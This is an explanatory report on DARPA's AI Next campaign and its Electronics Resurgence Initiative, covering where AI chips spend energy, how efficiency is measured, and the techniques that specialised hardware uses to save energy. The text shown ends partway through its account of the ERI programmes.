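# DARPA's AI Next campaign and the effort to make AI computation faster and more power-efficient

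## AI Next, its high-performance thrust and how computing efficiency is measured

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), founded in 1958, funds high-risk research within the United States Department of Defense. Its stated mission is "to create and prevent technological surprise for national security". In September 2018 the agency announced AI Next, a campaign that brought much of its work on artificial intelligence under one name. DARPA (2018) promised more than $2 billion over several years for "new and existing programs", of which there were about 50 according to a summary page, DARPA's *AI Next*. Part of the money therefore went to work already under way. Neither source shows how the total was divided among the campaign's areas.

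*AI Next Campaign*, a page on DARPA's website, names five areas: New Capabilities (using AI in the agency's own projects and automating Defense Department business), Robust AI (understanding how AI systems fail), Adversarial AI (protecting AI systems against deception and corrupted data), High Performance AI, and Next Generation AI (systems that can explain themselves and use common sense). Steven Walker, then the agency's director, presented the campaign mainly as a search for machines that could reason in context and adapt to new situations. Power use appeared in one item of a list, "reducing power, data, and performance inefficiencies".

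In the longer page's paragraph on High Performance AI, DARPA credits the success of machine learning to large data sets, software libraries and a decade of faster computers. It calls more performance at lower electrical power "essential" for data centres and for tactical deployments, meaning use by military units in the field. The agency reports research on chip designs specific to AI, and claims to have demonstrated 1000-fold gains with analogue circuits. It was also looking for ways to train systems with far fewer labelled examples. The paragraph gives a general direction but sets no target, and its wording may have changed since 2018, since the same page mentions events of August 2019. More definite information has to come from individual programmes, such as Real Time Machine Learning (RTML), which DARPA opened in 2019 to generate AI chip designs automatically.

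Low power matters in a data centre because electricity and cooling cost money and can run short. It matters in a drone, a vehicle or a soldier's pack because each has a fixed allowance of size, weight and power (SWaP, to which DARPA sometimes adds a C for cost). Breaking Defense (2024) reported that it can be impossible to make an AI system compact enough to work in such places. A 100-watt-hour battery can run a 20-watt computer for five hours, but for less time on a small drone, where it also has to turn the rotors.

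### Why power was the limit in 2018

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a given area of chip would double every year. In 1975 he revised the interval to two years. The prediction became known as Moore's law. A companion rule, from the engineer Robert Dennard, is that each transistor needs less power as transistors shrink, so a square millimetre of silicon draws about the same power however many it holds.

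The reason lies in a short formula, which appears in slides by the computer architect John Hennessy that the Open Networking Foundation (2020) published:

$$P = f \times C V^2$$

Here *f* is the frequency at which the circuit switches, *C* its capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) and *V* the voltage. If engineers shrink a transistor to 0.7 of its former length and width, its area falls to 0.49 of what it was. Capacitance and voltage both fall to 0.7 of their former values, so the energy of one switching, $CV^2$, falls to 0.7 cubed, or 0.34. The smaller transistor can also switch about 1.43 times as fast, so its power falls to 0.49 of the old figure, the same proportion as its area. A chip of the same area can therefore hold twice as many transistors, each running faster, at the same total power, and it performs 2.9 times as many switchings per joule.

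All of this depends on lowering the voltage, which engineers could not keep doing because transistors designed for very low voltages leak current even when they are off. If the voltage stays the same while everything else in the example happens as before, power per square millimetre doubles with each generation. The chip then overheats unless its owner slows it down or switches parts of it off.

According to Hennessy and Patterson (2019), in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, Dennard scaling slowed markedly in 2007 and had faded to almost nothing by 2012. Moore's law began to slip around 2000, they write, and by 2018 chips were about 15-fold short of its prediction. DARPA (2017) held that the law still applied, but with increasing difficulty and expense. As these trends slowed, so did improvements in ordinary processors. Their speed on a standard set of integer programs had once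 grown by 52% a year, but by the late 2010s growth was down to about 3%, a doubling in twenty years. Putting more processor cores on each chip had helped for a while, but a program always has some steps that must run one after another. If those steps make up just 1% of the running time, 64 cores finish the job less than 40 times as fast as one, while all 64 draw power.

Neural networks, meanwhile, needed far more computation each year. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years would have given a factor of 7. Estimates covering the longer period to 2022 put the doubling time at nearly six months, which is still about four times the pace of Moore's law. Better chips explain only part of this growth. OpenAI attributed it primarily to researchers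 who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Using more chips takes more electricity unless each chip does more computation per joule.

DARPA had begun to respond before AI Next. In June 2017 it launched the Electronics Resurgence Initiative (ERI), a group of programmes on new chip materials, architectures and design methods. By the following spring ERI had become a five-year plan that DARPA (2018) said could exceed $1.5 billion. MIT Technology Review put this at around four times the agency's typical annual spending on hardware. In *Beyond Scaling* (2017), DARPA reasoned that specialised circuits can be much faster and more energy-efficient than general-purpose ones but costly and slow to develop, so better design tools could open them to many more users. Bill Chappell, whose office ran the initiative, described a move "from an era of generalized hardware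 to specialized systems" when DARPA (2018) announced its second phase.

The campaign page lists ERI under New Capabilities, not High Performance AI, as an example of more than 60 existing DARPA programmes that apply AI. The list does not mention ERI's role in supplying hardware for AI. ERI's chip research clearly overlaps with the high-performance thrust and belongs in any account of efficient AI computation. But ERI's budget is not the thrust's budget, and adding the two headline sums together would be a mistake.

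### Operations, joules and TOPS per watt

A neural network's computation is mostly a long series of weighted sums. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, called weights, and adds up the products. One multiplication plus one addition to the running total is a multiply-accumulate, or MAC. Semiconductor Engineering's *One More Time* explains that vendors count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. A neuron with 1,000 inputs therefore takes 2,000 operations. If the numbers are in floating-point form (a computer's version of scientific notation), each operation is a FLOP.

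The amount of work in an operation, however, depends on the precision of the numbers. Chip makers quote operations per second for 4-bit integers, 8-bit integers or 16-bit floating-point numbers, and multiplying two 4-bit integers takes much less circuitry than multiplying two numbers in either of the other formats. These figures are comparable only if the precision is the same.

Training sets a network's weights, and inference applies the finished network to new inputs. OpenAI's analysis illustrates the gap between them with ResNet, a network that classifies images. ResNet needs 11.4 billion MACs, or 22.8 billion operations, to classify one image. Training went through 1.2 million images 128 times, and each pass took three times as much computation as inference because corrections to the weights also had to travel back through the network. The total is about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, the same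 as classifying some 460 million images. A popular network can reach that number of uses quickly, and OpenAI believed in 2018 that most neural-network computation was going into inference.

Now for energy. A joule is an amount of energy, and a watt is a rate of one joule per second. The usual yardstick for AI chips is TOPS/W, trillions of operations per second per watt, which *When In-memory Computing Meets Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) defines as

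$$\text{TOPS/W} = \frac{\text{operations (in trillions)}}{\text{latency} \times \text{power}}$$

Latency is the time from input to answer. A watt is one joule per second, so the seconds cancel in TOPS/W, which measures trillions of operations per joule. A chip at 10 TOPS/W does 10<sup>13</sup> operations per joule, so each operation takes 10<sup>-13</sup> joule, or 0.1 picojoule (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule). An operation takes 1 picojoule at 1 TOPS/W and 0.01 picojoule at 100 TOPS/W. At 10 TOPS/W, ResNet uses 2.3 millijoules per image, or 68 milliwatts at thirty images a second.

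Throughput is the number of answers, or of operations, that a system completes per second. A system with high throughput can still have high latency. Many systems process inputs in batches, because loading the weights once for a whole batch saves work. If a camera supplies 30 frames a second and the chip takes them 60 at a time, the first frame waits about two seconds before processing starts. That delay matters for a drone flying towards a tree, but not for an archive of satellite pictures.

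### Peak and delivered efficiency

Sixty-eight milliwatts for live image recognition would be a trivial load on almost any battery, which is reason to doubt the figure. It assumes that the chip always works at its rated efficiency, but ratings normally describe the peak, when every arithmetic unit is busy. Delivered efficiency, the useful operations per joule on a real task, is lower because units sit idle while they wait for data from memory or when the network's layers do not fill the chip.

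The gap between theoretical and measured speed varies a great deal. *Bosch Deep Learning Hardware Benchmark* (2020) gives the simplest case, in which a vendor measures *t* operations per second with half the processing units in use, so the peak should be 2*t*. When OpenAI had to estimate computation from hardware and running time, it typically assumed that graphics processors (GPUs) achieved 33% of their theoretical speed and ordinary processors 17%. *A Construction Kit for Efficient Low Power Neural Network Accelerator Designs* (2021) cites a test in which throughput was 20 times lower than the datasheet figure.

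These losses of speed also reduce operations per joule, because a chip draws some power whenever it is on, so its power doesn't fall in proportion to its speed. For example, a hypothetical chip might have a peak of 10 TOPS at 1 watt. If a real task keeps a fifth of its units busy, it delivers 2 TOPS. If power drops only to half a watt, its efficiency is 4 TOPS/W, compared with 10 on the datasheet. Small battery-powered devices are especially prone to this because they spend much of their time near idle.

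Efficiency is better measured by the work a system completes. Chip designers can report joules per inference, one of the standard quantities in *DSLR-CNN* (2025). *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) recommended reporting actual run times on various networks rather than peak throughput. The most thorough attempt is *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Rajan and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 1,841 measurements from 60 systems, ranging from milliwatt sensors to data-centre machines, and expressed efficiency in samples processed per joule.

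They warn against two shortcuts. Measuring only the accelerator (the processor that does the neural-network arithmetic) leaves out the host computer and the network connections, which makes the system look more efficient than it is. Using the equipment's rated power often grossly overstates what it draws, which makes the system look less efficient. Their own method does not yet cover storage nodes or all forms of cooling. On comparable hardware, software changes that reduced performance by less than 1% raised energy efficiency by up to 28%, so a comparison of chips needs to account for the software they run.

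### From a design file to a chip

A general-purpose processor, such as a laptop's central processing unit (CPU), can run any program, but it uses extra energy to provide that flexibility. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a chip designed for one task or a narrow family of tasks. Hennessy and Patterson place programmable accelerators such as GPUs between the two, because they suit a class of applications and can still run new code. Many engineers use "ASIC" more loosely to include programmable AI accelerators that do little besides run neural networks.

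To make an ASIC, designers first describe the circuit in a language such as Verilog, precisely enough for software to turn the description into a network of logic gates. Other software then places the gates on the chip's surface and routes the wires between them, producing a GDSII file that holds the geometric shapes of every layer of the chip. Sending this file to the factory is called tape-out. Fixing a design error before tape-out takes an edit and another run of the tools, but fixing one afterwards can require a new round of manufacturing. Software can also estimate a layout's speed, area and power before manufacturing, and many published efficiency figures are such estimates.

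The evidence on what efficient-AI research has achieved therefore varies in strength. Calculations based on the energy of each operation and memory access can give an upper limit on the possible saving, but real chips may save much less. Solicitations and budgets show what DARPA asked for and planned to spend, and mostly predate any results. A simulated layout proves that a design tool can take a circuit through to GDSII, but its power figures are only as accurate as the software's models. Laboratory measurements on a finished chip show how much power it drew on a particular task, though they sometimes leave out the memory and host computer. Case histories can establish that somebody adopted a design, but seldom how much of the credit belongs to DARPA and how much to a company's own investment. Industry trends reflect the combined effect of all such work on the cost of computation, which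 is the quantity that matters for governing AI through computing power. Nobody can trace those trends to a single programme.

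## Where a chip's energy goes and what specialised hardware can save

A chip that runs a neural network spends energy on arithmetic and on moving the numbers that the arithmetic needs. Suppose the network takes $N$ operations at $e$ joules each, and the chip reads or writes memory level $i$ a total of $A_i$ times at $m_i$ joules a time. The total is

$$E = N e + \sum_i A_i m_i$$

Memory has levels because no single kind both holds a lot of data and takes little energy to read. Registers sit beside the arithmetic units and hold a few dozen numbers. Static RAM (SRAM) is on the same chip and holds thousands or millions. Dynamic RAM (DRAM), usually on separate chips, holds billions.

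### What an operation and a fetch cost

*Computing's Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)* (Horowitz, 2014) is a common source for the energy used by individual operations. Its figures describe a 45-nanometre manufacturing process that was already several years old. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) restates them as 0.4 to 3.7 picojoules for a floating-point operation, 10 to 100 for a read from on-chip cache, and 1,300 to 2,600 for a 64-bit access to off-chip memory. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (Pedram, Richardson and colleagues, 2016), which Horowitz co-wrote, gives a finer breakdown for a 45-nanometre process, shown below in picojoules.

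| Step | 16-bit integers | 64-bit floating point |
|---|---|---|
| Add | 0.18 | 5 |
| Multiply | 0.62 | 20 |
| Read a 16-word register file | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Read a 4K-word SRAM | 8 | 26 |
| Read a 32K-word SRAM | 11 | 47 |
| Read DRAM | 640 | 2,560 |

A layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each has a million weights and needs a million MACs. In 16-bit integers, each MAC (a multiplication and an addition) uses 0.8 picojoules, so the arithmetic uses 0.8 microjoules. Reading every weight once from DRAM uses 640 microjoules, 800 times as much. If the chip reads each weight once for a batch of 100 input vectors, the reading falls to 6.4 microjoules per vector, which is still eight times the energy of the arithmetic.

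The difference comes mostly from wires. A read has to charge the wires that carry the address across the memory and the data back, and a wire's capacitance grows in proportion to its length, according to lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania. A square memory with four times as many cells has wires twice as long, so the energy of a read grows roughly as the square root of capacity. *A Construction Kit for Efficient Low Power Neural Network Accelerator Designs* lists an energy per 16-bit word of 1.2 picojoules for a 1-kilobyte SRAM and 3.19 picojoules for an 8-kilobyte one. The increase is a factor of 2.7, close to the 2.8 expected from the square-root rule.

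Newer processes have widened the gap, because shrinking a transistor reduces its own capacitance but not that of the wiring around it. A 2015 article in *IEEE Solid-State Circuits Magazine* concluded that data transfer therefore dominates the energy use of complex chips as transistors shrink. According to *Data Gravity*, the energy of a 32-bit floating-point operation fell from 3.7 picojoules at 45 nanometres to 1.31 at 7 nanometres, while that of a 64-bit DRAM access stayed at about 1,300, raising the ratio between them from about 350 to about 990.

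That ratio depends heavily on the kind of DRAM. Xiaoyu Ma and David Patterson of Google give rough power and bandwidth figures for current memories in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026). Dividing power by bandwidth gives the energy per bit at full speed.

| Memory | Power | Bandwidth | Energy per bit | Energy per 16-bit weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
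| HBM4 stack (high-bandwidth memory, for data-centre chips) | 40 W | 1,638 GB/s | 3.1 pJ | 49 pJ |
| LPDDR5 module (low-power memory) | 3 W | 51 GB/s | 7.4 pJ | 118 pJ |
| DDR5 module (standard memory) | 12 W | 51 GB/s | 29 pJ | 471 pJ |

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) puts a DRAM access at about 5 picojoules per bit, which is within this range, and a 16-bit floating-point operation at about 0.15 picojoules. Fetching one weight from even the most energy-efficient memory in the table takes as much energy as about 300 of these operations.

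This problem affects large language models more than most networks. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and *Tri-Stack-PIM* (2026) notes that for each new token the chip must fetch all the model's weights again, plus a store of intermediate results that grows with the length of the text. For a hypothetical model with 10 billion 16-bit weights in HBM4, fetching the weights takes about 0.49 joules per token and the arithmetic about 0.003. Serving 100 users together spreads the energy of fetching the weights over 100 tokens, which brings it close to that of the arithmetic, but each user still has a separate store of intermediate results. Hardware has become less suited to this workload. Ma and Patterson report that the speed of NVIDIA's GPUs on 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

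### Fewer instructions and more reuse

Before a CPU adds two numbers, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and schedule it. According to the University of Pennsylvania slides, a whole instruction uses about 100 times as much energy as the arithmetic in it. A specialised circuit avoids most of this overhead because the sequence of steps is built into the hardware, or because one instruction covers thousands of operations.

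Specialised hardware is less flexible, and an accelerator takes up chip area even when idle. The
 area matters less because power limits already force chips to leave some transistors switched off (engineers call these dark silicon), so an idle accelerator may occupy space that would have gone unused anyway. However, *Sustainable Hardware Specialization* (2024) counts the emissions from manufacturing the extra transistors as a drawback.

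Removing instructions does not reduce the energy spent on memory accesses. The main way to reduce that is to use each fetched number many times. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) does this with a systolic array, a grid of identical cells that each contain little more than a multiplier, an adder and a few registers. Each cell holds one weight. An input enters at the left edge of its row and moves one cell to the right at every clock tick. Each cell multiplies the input by its weight, adds the product to a partial sum from the cell above, and passes the new sum down. The sum that leaves the bottom of a column is the complete weighted sum for one neuron.

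A full 256-by-256 array performs 65,536 MACs per tick but takes in only 256 inputs and puts out 256 sums. That is 128 MACs for every number that enters or leaves. In *Architectures for the AI Era* (2025), Norman Jouppi of Google says the array reuses fetched data more than 100 times and reduces the energy overhead of each computation more than tenfold. The cells connect directly to their neighbours, so the wires are short.

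But the array is efficient only when a layer is large enough to fill it and many inputs pass through before the next set of weights arrives. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 neurons fills 15% of the cells. When a model generates tokens one at a time for a single user, only one input passes through each set of weights, and the array is then idle while the next set loads from DRAM.

Software can get some of the same benefit on any processor by reordering the work. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices in the obvious way reads the second matrix again for every row of the first, which takes about $n^3$ reads. If the program instead works on blocks of *b* by *b* numbers that fit in on-chip memory, the count falls to $2n^3/b + 2n^2$, according to Pedram and colleagues. With *n* at 4,096 and *b* at 256, that is about 120 times fewer. Part of the gain credited to a new accelerator may come from this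 kind of reordering, so a fair comparison would also use reordered code on the older chip.

### Smaller numbers and skipped zeros

Quantisation stores each weight as a small integer and multiplies by a common scale factor afterwards. If a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1, then with 8-bit integers from −127 to 127, a weight of 0.05 is stored as 6, which scales back to 6/127, or about 0.047. With 4-bit integers from −7 to 7, it rounds to zero. Smaller integers save energy because long multiplication of two *n*-digit numbers takes about $n^2$ single-digit products, so halving the number of digits removes about three quarters of the multiplier's work.

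In the example layer, going from 16 to 8 bits reduces the energy for arithmetic from 0.8 to roughly 0.25 microjoules, but the energy for DRAM reads only halves, from 640 to 320 microjoules, so the layer as a whole uses half the energy. *PokeBNN* (2021), a study of networks with one-bit weights, proposes a measure of computing cost that leaves out SRAM reads, partly because SRAM energy has fallen more slowly than arithmetic energy. At one bit, arithmetic uses so little energy that the omitted SRAM reads could easily use more.

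Lower precision does not always reduce accuracy. Google's software already kept numbers for training in a 16-bit format called BF16, which has the range of a 32-bit number but fewer significant digits. Jouppi's team found that a chip could multiply in BF16, add up the products in 32 bits and get the same results as the existing software. With too few bits, errors appear, and they can be rare enough for tests to miss. Jouppi warns that with large language models, one mistake in a billion can make the news.

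A chip can also save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, which add nothing to the sum. Many networks produce many zeros because a common type of neuron outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative, and engineers can create more by deleting the weights that matter least. The chip then stores only the non-zero weights and their positions. If 90% of a set of 16-bit weights are zero and each remaining weight needs a 4-bit position, storage falls eightfold rather than tenfold.

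The larger benefit comes when a compressed network fits on the chip. *Domain-Specific Hardware* (2020), a set of online reading notes on a research article, reports a 30-fold reduction that lets most networks fit into local memory. According to the notes, reading local memory takes about a hundredth of the energy of reading off-chip memory. The same reduction would shrink the example layer from 2 megabytes to about 67 kilobytes, roughly the capacity of the larger SRAM in the table. A 16-bit read from that SRAM takes 11 picojoules, compared with 640 from off-chip memory.

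Sparsity makes computation irregular because non-zero weights fall in unpredictable places. Some arithmetic units finish early and wait for others, and the steady rhythm of a systolic array is hard to maintain. Sparsity also makes efficiency figures harder to interpret. Pedram and colleagues advise against comparing sparse and dense methods by energy per operation, because the dense method looks better on that measure even though it does many more operations.

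### Memory stacked close to logic

When the weights do not fit on the chip, designers can move the memory closer to the processor. Data-centre accelerators already use stacks of DRAM next to the processor on an interposer, a base layer that carries the wires between them. In this layout, all the data has to pass through the chips' edges. *DeepStack* (2026) describes placing DRAM directly on top of the logic instead, with vertical connections over the whole surface.

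Ma and Patterson estimate that putting the processor into the bottom layer of an HBM stack reduces power by a factor of two to three and leaves bandwidth unchanged. For the hypothetical 10-billion-weight model, that would cut the energy per token from 0.49 joules to between 0.16 and 0.24. Custom stacks with denser connections could do better.

A stack of chips has less surface to lose heat through than the same chips laid side by side. One solution is to run the logic slowly at low voltage, which suits token generation because it needs little arithmetic per byte read. Memory makers and processor designers would also have to agree on an interface. By Ma and Patterson's figures, HBM's price per gigabyte rose 1.35-fold between 2023 and 2025, while that of standard DDR4 memory fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025.

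Designers can go further and put small processors on the DRAM chip itself, next to each bank of memory. Ma and Patterson say this gives 5 to 10 times the standard bandwidth per watt, compared with 2 to 5 times for logic on a separate chip nearby. They still prefer the separate chip for data centres, because manufacturers tune DRAM processes for storage, which makes logic built with them slower and more power-hungry. Programmers would also have to split a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely exchange data. Ma and Patterson think processors on the DRAM chip are plausible for phones, which run smaller models for one user.

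### Arithmetic inside an analogue memory array

Analogue in-memory computing avoids fetching the weights at all. The chip stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell, which is a measure of how easily current flows through it. The cells form a grid, each joining a horizontal row wire to a vertical column wire, and the chip applies the inputs to the rows as voltages. By Ohm's law, the cell where row *i* meets column *j* passes a current $G_{ij}V_i$. Currents that flow into one wire add up, so the column carries

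$$I_j = \sum_i G_{ij} V_i$$

The column's total current is the weighted sum for neuron *j*. If three cells have conductances of 10, 20 and 5 microsiemens and receive 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 volts, they pass 1, 4 and 1.5 microamperes, which add up to 6.5 microamperes in the column. All the columns compute their sums at the same time. Since a conductance cannot be negative, designers often use two cells for each weight and subtract one cell's current from the other's.

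A digital circuit tolerates small disturbances because it still reads a slightly low 1 as a 1. In an analogue array, the current represents the result, so any disturbance introduces an error. Some of this error is noise, which differs from one reading to the next. Averaging reduces noise but requires extra readings. Device variation is harder to remove. Two cells set to the same conductance end up slightly different, and the difference may grow over time.

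Such errors do not average out in a neural network's long sums, because the network adds positive and negative products that cancel one another. With random signs, the sum and its error both grow as the square root of the number of cells, so a random 5% error in each of 256 equal cells leaves the total off by about 5%. If all the products had the same sign, the total would be off by only about 0.3%.

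An analogue-to-digital converter then turns the current back into a number. Suppose a column adds 256 products of 4-bit inputs and 4-bit weights. Each product can be as large as 225 and the sum as large as 57,600, which takes 16 bits to represent exactly. An 8-bit converter distinguishes only 256 levels, each 225 units wide. In a converter limited by thermal noise, each additional bit requires halving the noise voltage, which takes four times the capacitance and so, by the $CV^2$ rule, four times the energy. Longer columns spread the energy of each conversion over more MACs but produce sums that need more bits.

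*MF-Net* (2021) reports that conversion took 55% of the energy and analogue arithmetic 44% in one design, an SRAM array simulated at 45 nanometres. A US Department of Defense list, *Artificial Intelligence Hardware (AI HW) Projects*, also calls the converters "area- and power-demanding" and describes a project led by Purdue University to replace them with a simpler circuit.

A digital form of in-memory computing needs no converter. According to *Benchmarking and modeling of analog and digital SRAM in-memory computing architectures* (2023), it typically puts a single logic gate at each cell to multiply one bit by another, and ordinary digital circuits add up the results. The arithmetic is exact, but the chip must switch those gates and adders as well as the memory wires, and it cannot use all the rows at once the way an analogue array does.

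### The limit for a whole system

Each of these techniques reduces some part of the energy account and leaves the rest alone. Suppose a share *f* of a system's energy goes to something that new hardware does *s* times as efficiently. If the old total was 1, the new total is $(1-f) + f/s$, and the system as a whole improves by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Amdahl's law, which computer architects first applied to running time, also applies to energy. If specialised hardware makes the operations that use 90% of a chip's energy 1000 times more efficient, the overall gain is 1/(0.1 + 0.0009), or about 9.9-fold, because the other 10% is unchanged.

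| Share of energy affected | Overall gain if that share improves 10-fold | Overall gain if it improves 1000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 |

Pedram and colleagues applied the rule to processors. Memory, including DRAM, accounts for well over half of total system power, so a better arithmetic engine alone improves efficiency less than twofold. They conclude that very large gains are possible only for programs that leave DRAM idle almost all the time, and that designers should rewrite the algorithm before they design the chip. Most of the best designs they found for a matrix-multiplication accelerator divided energy about equally between computing and memory, so eliminating the energy used by either one would only about double efficiency. In *MF-Net*'s array, eliminating the energy used by the analogue arithmetic would improve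 efficiency by a factor of 1.8.

The formula's result depends on the energy shares put into it, and calculations on paper leave some of them out. SRAM leaks current while it holds data, which can matter more than access energy in a battery-powered sensor that is idle most of the day. Power conversion, the host computer and units waiting for data also use energy. The figures for arithmetic rest on assumptions too. *Energy awareness in low precision neural networks* (2022) estimated the power of small multipliers by simulating a 5-nanometre circuit on uniformly random inputs. The numbers in a real network are far from uniform, and a circuit's power depends on how many of its gates switch, which varies with the inputs. A finished chip may therefore save much less energy than calculated.

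### The 1000-fold claim and the accelerator wall

In its 2019 call for proposals, *Real Time Machine Learning (RTML)*, DARPA's Microsystems Technology Office treated it as well understood that circuits tuned to one application "can be 1000x more efficient" than general-purpose programmable ones. *Energy-Efficient Abundant-Data Computing* (Sabry Aly, Gao and colleagues, 2015) had claimed a gain of the same size from combining new transistors, new memories and 3D stacking. A later project on the Defense Department's list, also led from Stanford, uses some of the same technologies and aims for a 100-fold improvement over commercial CPUs and GPUs.

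Specialised hardware can be 1000 times as efficient as a CPU on the right task. An 8-bit addition took 0.03 picojoules at 45 nanometres, so a processor that uses more than 30 picojoules to execute one instruction uses over 1000 times the energy of the addition itself. Pedram and colleagues put the gains from accelerators at 10 to 1000 times "for some applications", so DARPA's figure is at the top of their range. A whole system could reach it only if specialisation removed practically all of the energy it uses. The potential gain over a GPU is much smaller, because a GPU already shares each instruction among many operations. Jouppi reports that Google's first TPU gave more than 10 times the performance of contemporary alternatives for the same lifetime cost, including electricity.

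Fuchs and Wentzlaff argued in *The Accelerator Wall* (2019) that designers mostly cannot repeat such a gain. They divided the improvement of specialised chips over time into the part due to better transistors and the remainder, which they called the chip specialisation return. They estimated the first part with a model built from the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff's most striking case is Bitcoin mining, where chips compute a single fixed function. Performance per square millimetre rose 510-fold across successive mining chips. Better transistors explain a factor of 307, which leaves a factor of about 1.7 for better design, and that design factor did not improve in the last two years of the data. Among video decoders, the most efficient chip processed 34 times as many pixels per joule as a 2006 baseline, but the best chips gained less than their transistors alone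 should have provided. For GPUs running five game benchmarks between 2011 and 2017, frames per joule rose 4.7- to 7.5-fold, of which better design accounts for a factor of between 1.0 and 1.5. Fuchs and Wentzlaff attribute this pattern to the limited number of ways to arrange a given computation on a given number of transistors. Once designers have found the good ones, further progress has to come from better transistors.

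The 1.7 figure is consistent with the 1000-fold claim because it compares mining chips with an earlier mining chip, not with a CPU. The jump from general to specialised hardware happens only once, so a forecast that treated it as the start of a trend would greatly overestimate later gains.

Bitcoin is also close to a worst case, because nobody can change the function to suit the chip. Designers of neural-network hardware can have the network changed to use fewer bits, more zeros or a different layer. *Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, argues that better design can still improve this hardware more than better transistors can. It models large language models as spending 64% of their running time on steps limited by arithmetic, 26% on steps limited by memory bandwidth and 10% on steps limited by delays. Moving from a 12-nanometre to a 3-nanometre process speeds up the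 arithmetic 14.5-fold but doesn't increase the bandwidth. If the delays shrink 2.6-fold, the whole workload runs 1/(0.26 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6), or 2.9 times as fast, compared with 8 times under the traditional reading of Moore's law. By contrast, a specialised 12-nanometre design called Galileo could outperform NVIDIA's 7- and 5-nanometre GPUs.

That would put neural-network chips well short of the wall. But the Galileo results come from modelling and simulation, and they concern speed rather than energy. In a check against two real GPU generations, the article's formula was close for the language model BERT (2.3-fold against a measured 2.1) and poor for a recommendation system (1.8 against 1.2). Results from chips in service do not settle the dispute either. Google Cloud reports, using January 2026 data, that its Ironwood TPU emits 3.7 times less carbon per operation than its predecessor,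 TPU v5p, but it does not separate the effect of the design from that of the manufacturing process.

### When the algorithm changes

Freedom to change the algorithm is also a drawback, because the algorithm may change after the chip is finished. In their 2023 paper on Google's TPU v4, Jouppi and colleagues documented how quickly the types of model in Google's production systems had changed since 2016. *Defying Moore* puts the typical development time of a chip at about 18 months, and a data-centre chip then has to earn back its cost over years of use.

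Ma and Patterson describe how two companies, Cerebras and Groq, filled very large chips with SRAM to avoid using DRAM. The idea was plausible when the companies started, about a decade ago, but large language models soon outgrew the on-chip memory, and both companies had to add external DRAM. Changes in models could also make chips with stacked memory and modest arithmetic capacity less useful. These chips suit models that generate one token at a time. They would run diffusion models poorly, because those models produce a whole output at once and then refine it in repeated passes, which takes more arithmetic. This would become a problem if diffusion became the usual way to generate text.

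Sara Hooker's 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* describes the reverse effect, in which a research idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its day, even if a rival idea is better. Her main example is deep neural networks, whose central methods existed for decades before GPUs, originally developed for video games, made them practical. If she is right, efficient accelerators for today's networks have a drawback that joules per operation do not measure. They would make other approaches look worse than they are, because researchers have to test those approaches on hardware that does not suit them.

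Designers can protect themselves by giving up some efficiency. Google designed its second TPU by adding matrix hardware to an ordinary programmable vector processor. *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization* (2026) argues for accelerators with limited generality, which can save chip area by doing the work of several fixed ones. It adds that designers need to think further ahead than before, because new chips are adopted more slowly and old ones therefore stay in service longer.

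## What DARPA funded, from its programme and budget records

DARPA set three problems for the Electronics Resurgence Initiative (ERI), one of which was how much efficiency to give up for flexibility. In September 2017 the agency announced six new programmes, two for each problem, and in July 2018 it named the research teams. It called the six the "Page 3" programmes after the third page of Moore's 1965 paper, where Moore suggested building large electronic systems out of smaller functional blocks and predicted that some circuits would become too complex to lay out by hand.

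Researchers in ERI's materials and integration branch were to find out whether new materials could keep improving silicon circuits as shrinking them became harder. The architectures branch was for specialised circuits that engineers could still program in ordinary ways. The design branch was meant to make complex chips far cheaper and quicker to design.

ERI included more than these six programmes. Slides by DARPA's then acting director, Highnam (2021), describe more than 20 "new and existing" programmes totalling $1.5 billion over five years, or about $300 million a year. Seven of them predated ERI's official start, and seven more joined later to work on defence applications, security and access to chip-making. The table lists the six Page 3 programmes and CHIPS, an older programme that DARPA brought into ERI.

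| Programme | What researchers were to build | Stated target |
|---|---|---|
| 3DSoC | Logic and memory in layers on one chip | Computing time cut more than 50-fold, with less power |
| FRANC | Circuits that process data where it is stored | Tenfold advances in embedded memory |
| SDH | Hardware that changes its layout of connections to suit the data | Nearly the performance of a custom chip |
| DSSoC | Chips that mix general and specialised processors for one field | No figure |
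| IDEA | Software that lays out a chip without human help | A finished layout within 24 hours |
| POSH | An open-source library of tested circuit blocks | No figure |
| CHIPS | Small reusable chips with standard connections | No figure |

### Less data movement: 3DSoC and FRANC

The materials branch dealt with memory access, the largest item in most accounts of computing's energy use. DARPA's *Research Teams Selected to Uncover Novel Materials and Approaches to Circuit Integration* (2018) presents both of the branch's programmes as answers to the "memory bottleneck", the time and power a computer spends reaching its memory.

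The Three Dimensional Monolithic System-on-a-Chip (3DSoC) programme aimed to put logic, memory and input/output circuits in layers on a single chip. "Monolithic" means that each layer is built directly on the one below, instead of joining separately made chips, so a great many short wires can connect the layers. DARPA chose two teams, one at the Georgia Institute of Technology and the other made up of Stanford, MIT and SkyWater, a foundry that makes chips to other companies' designs.

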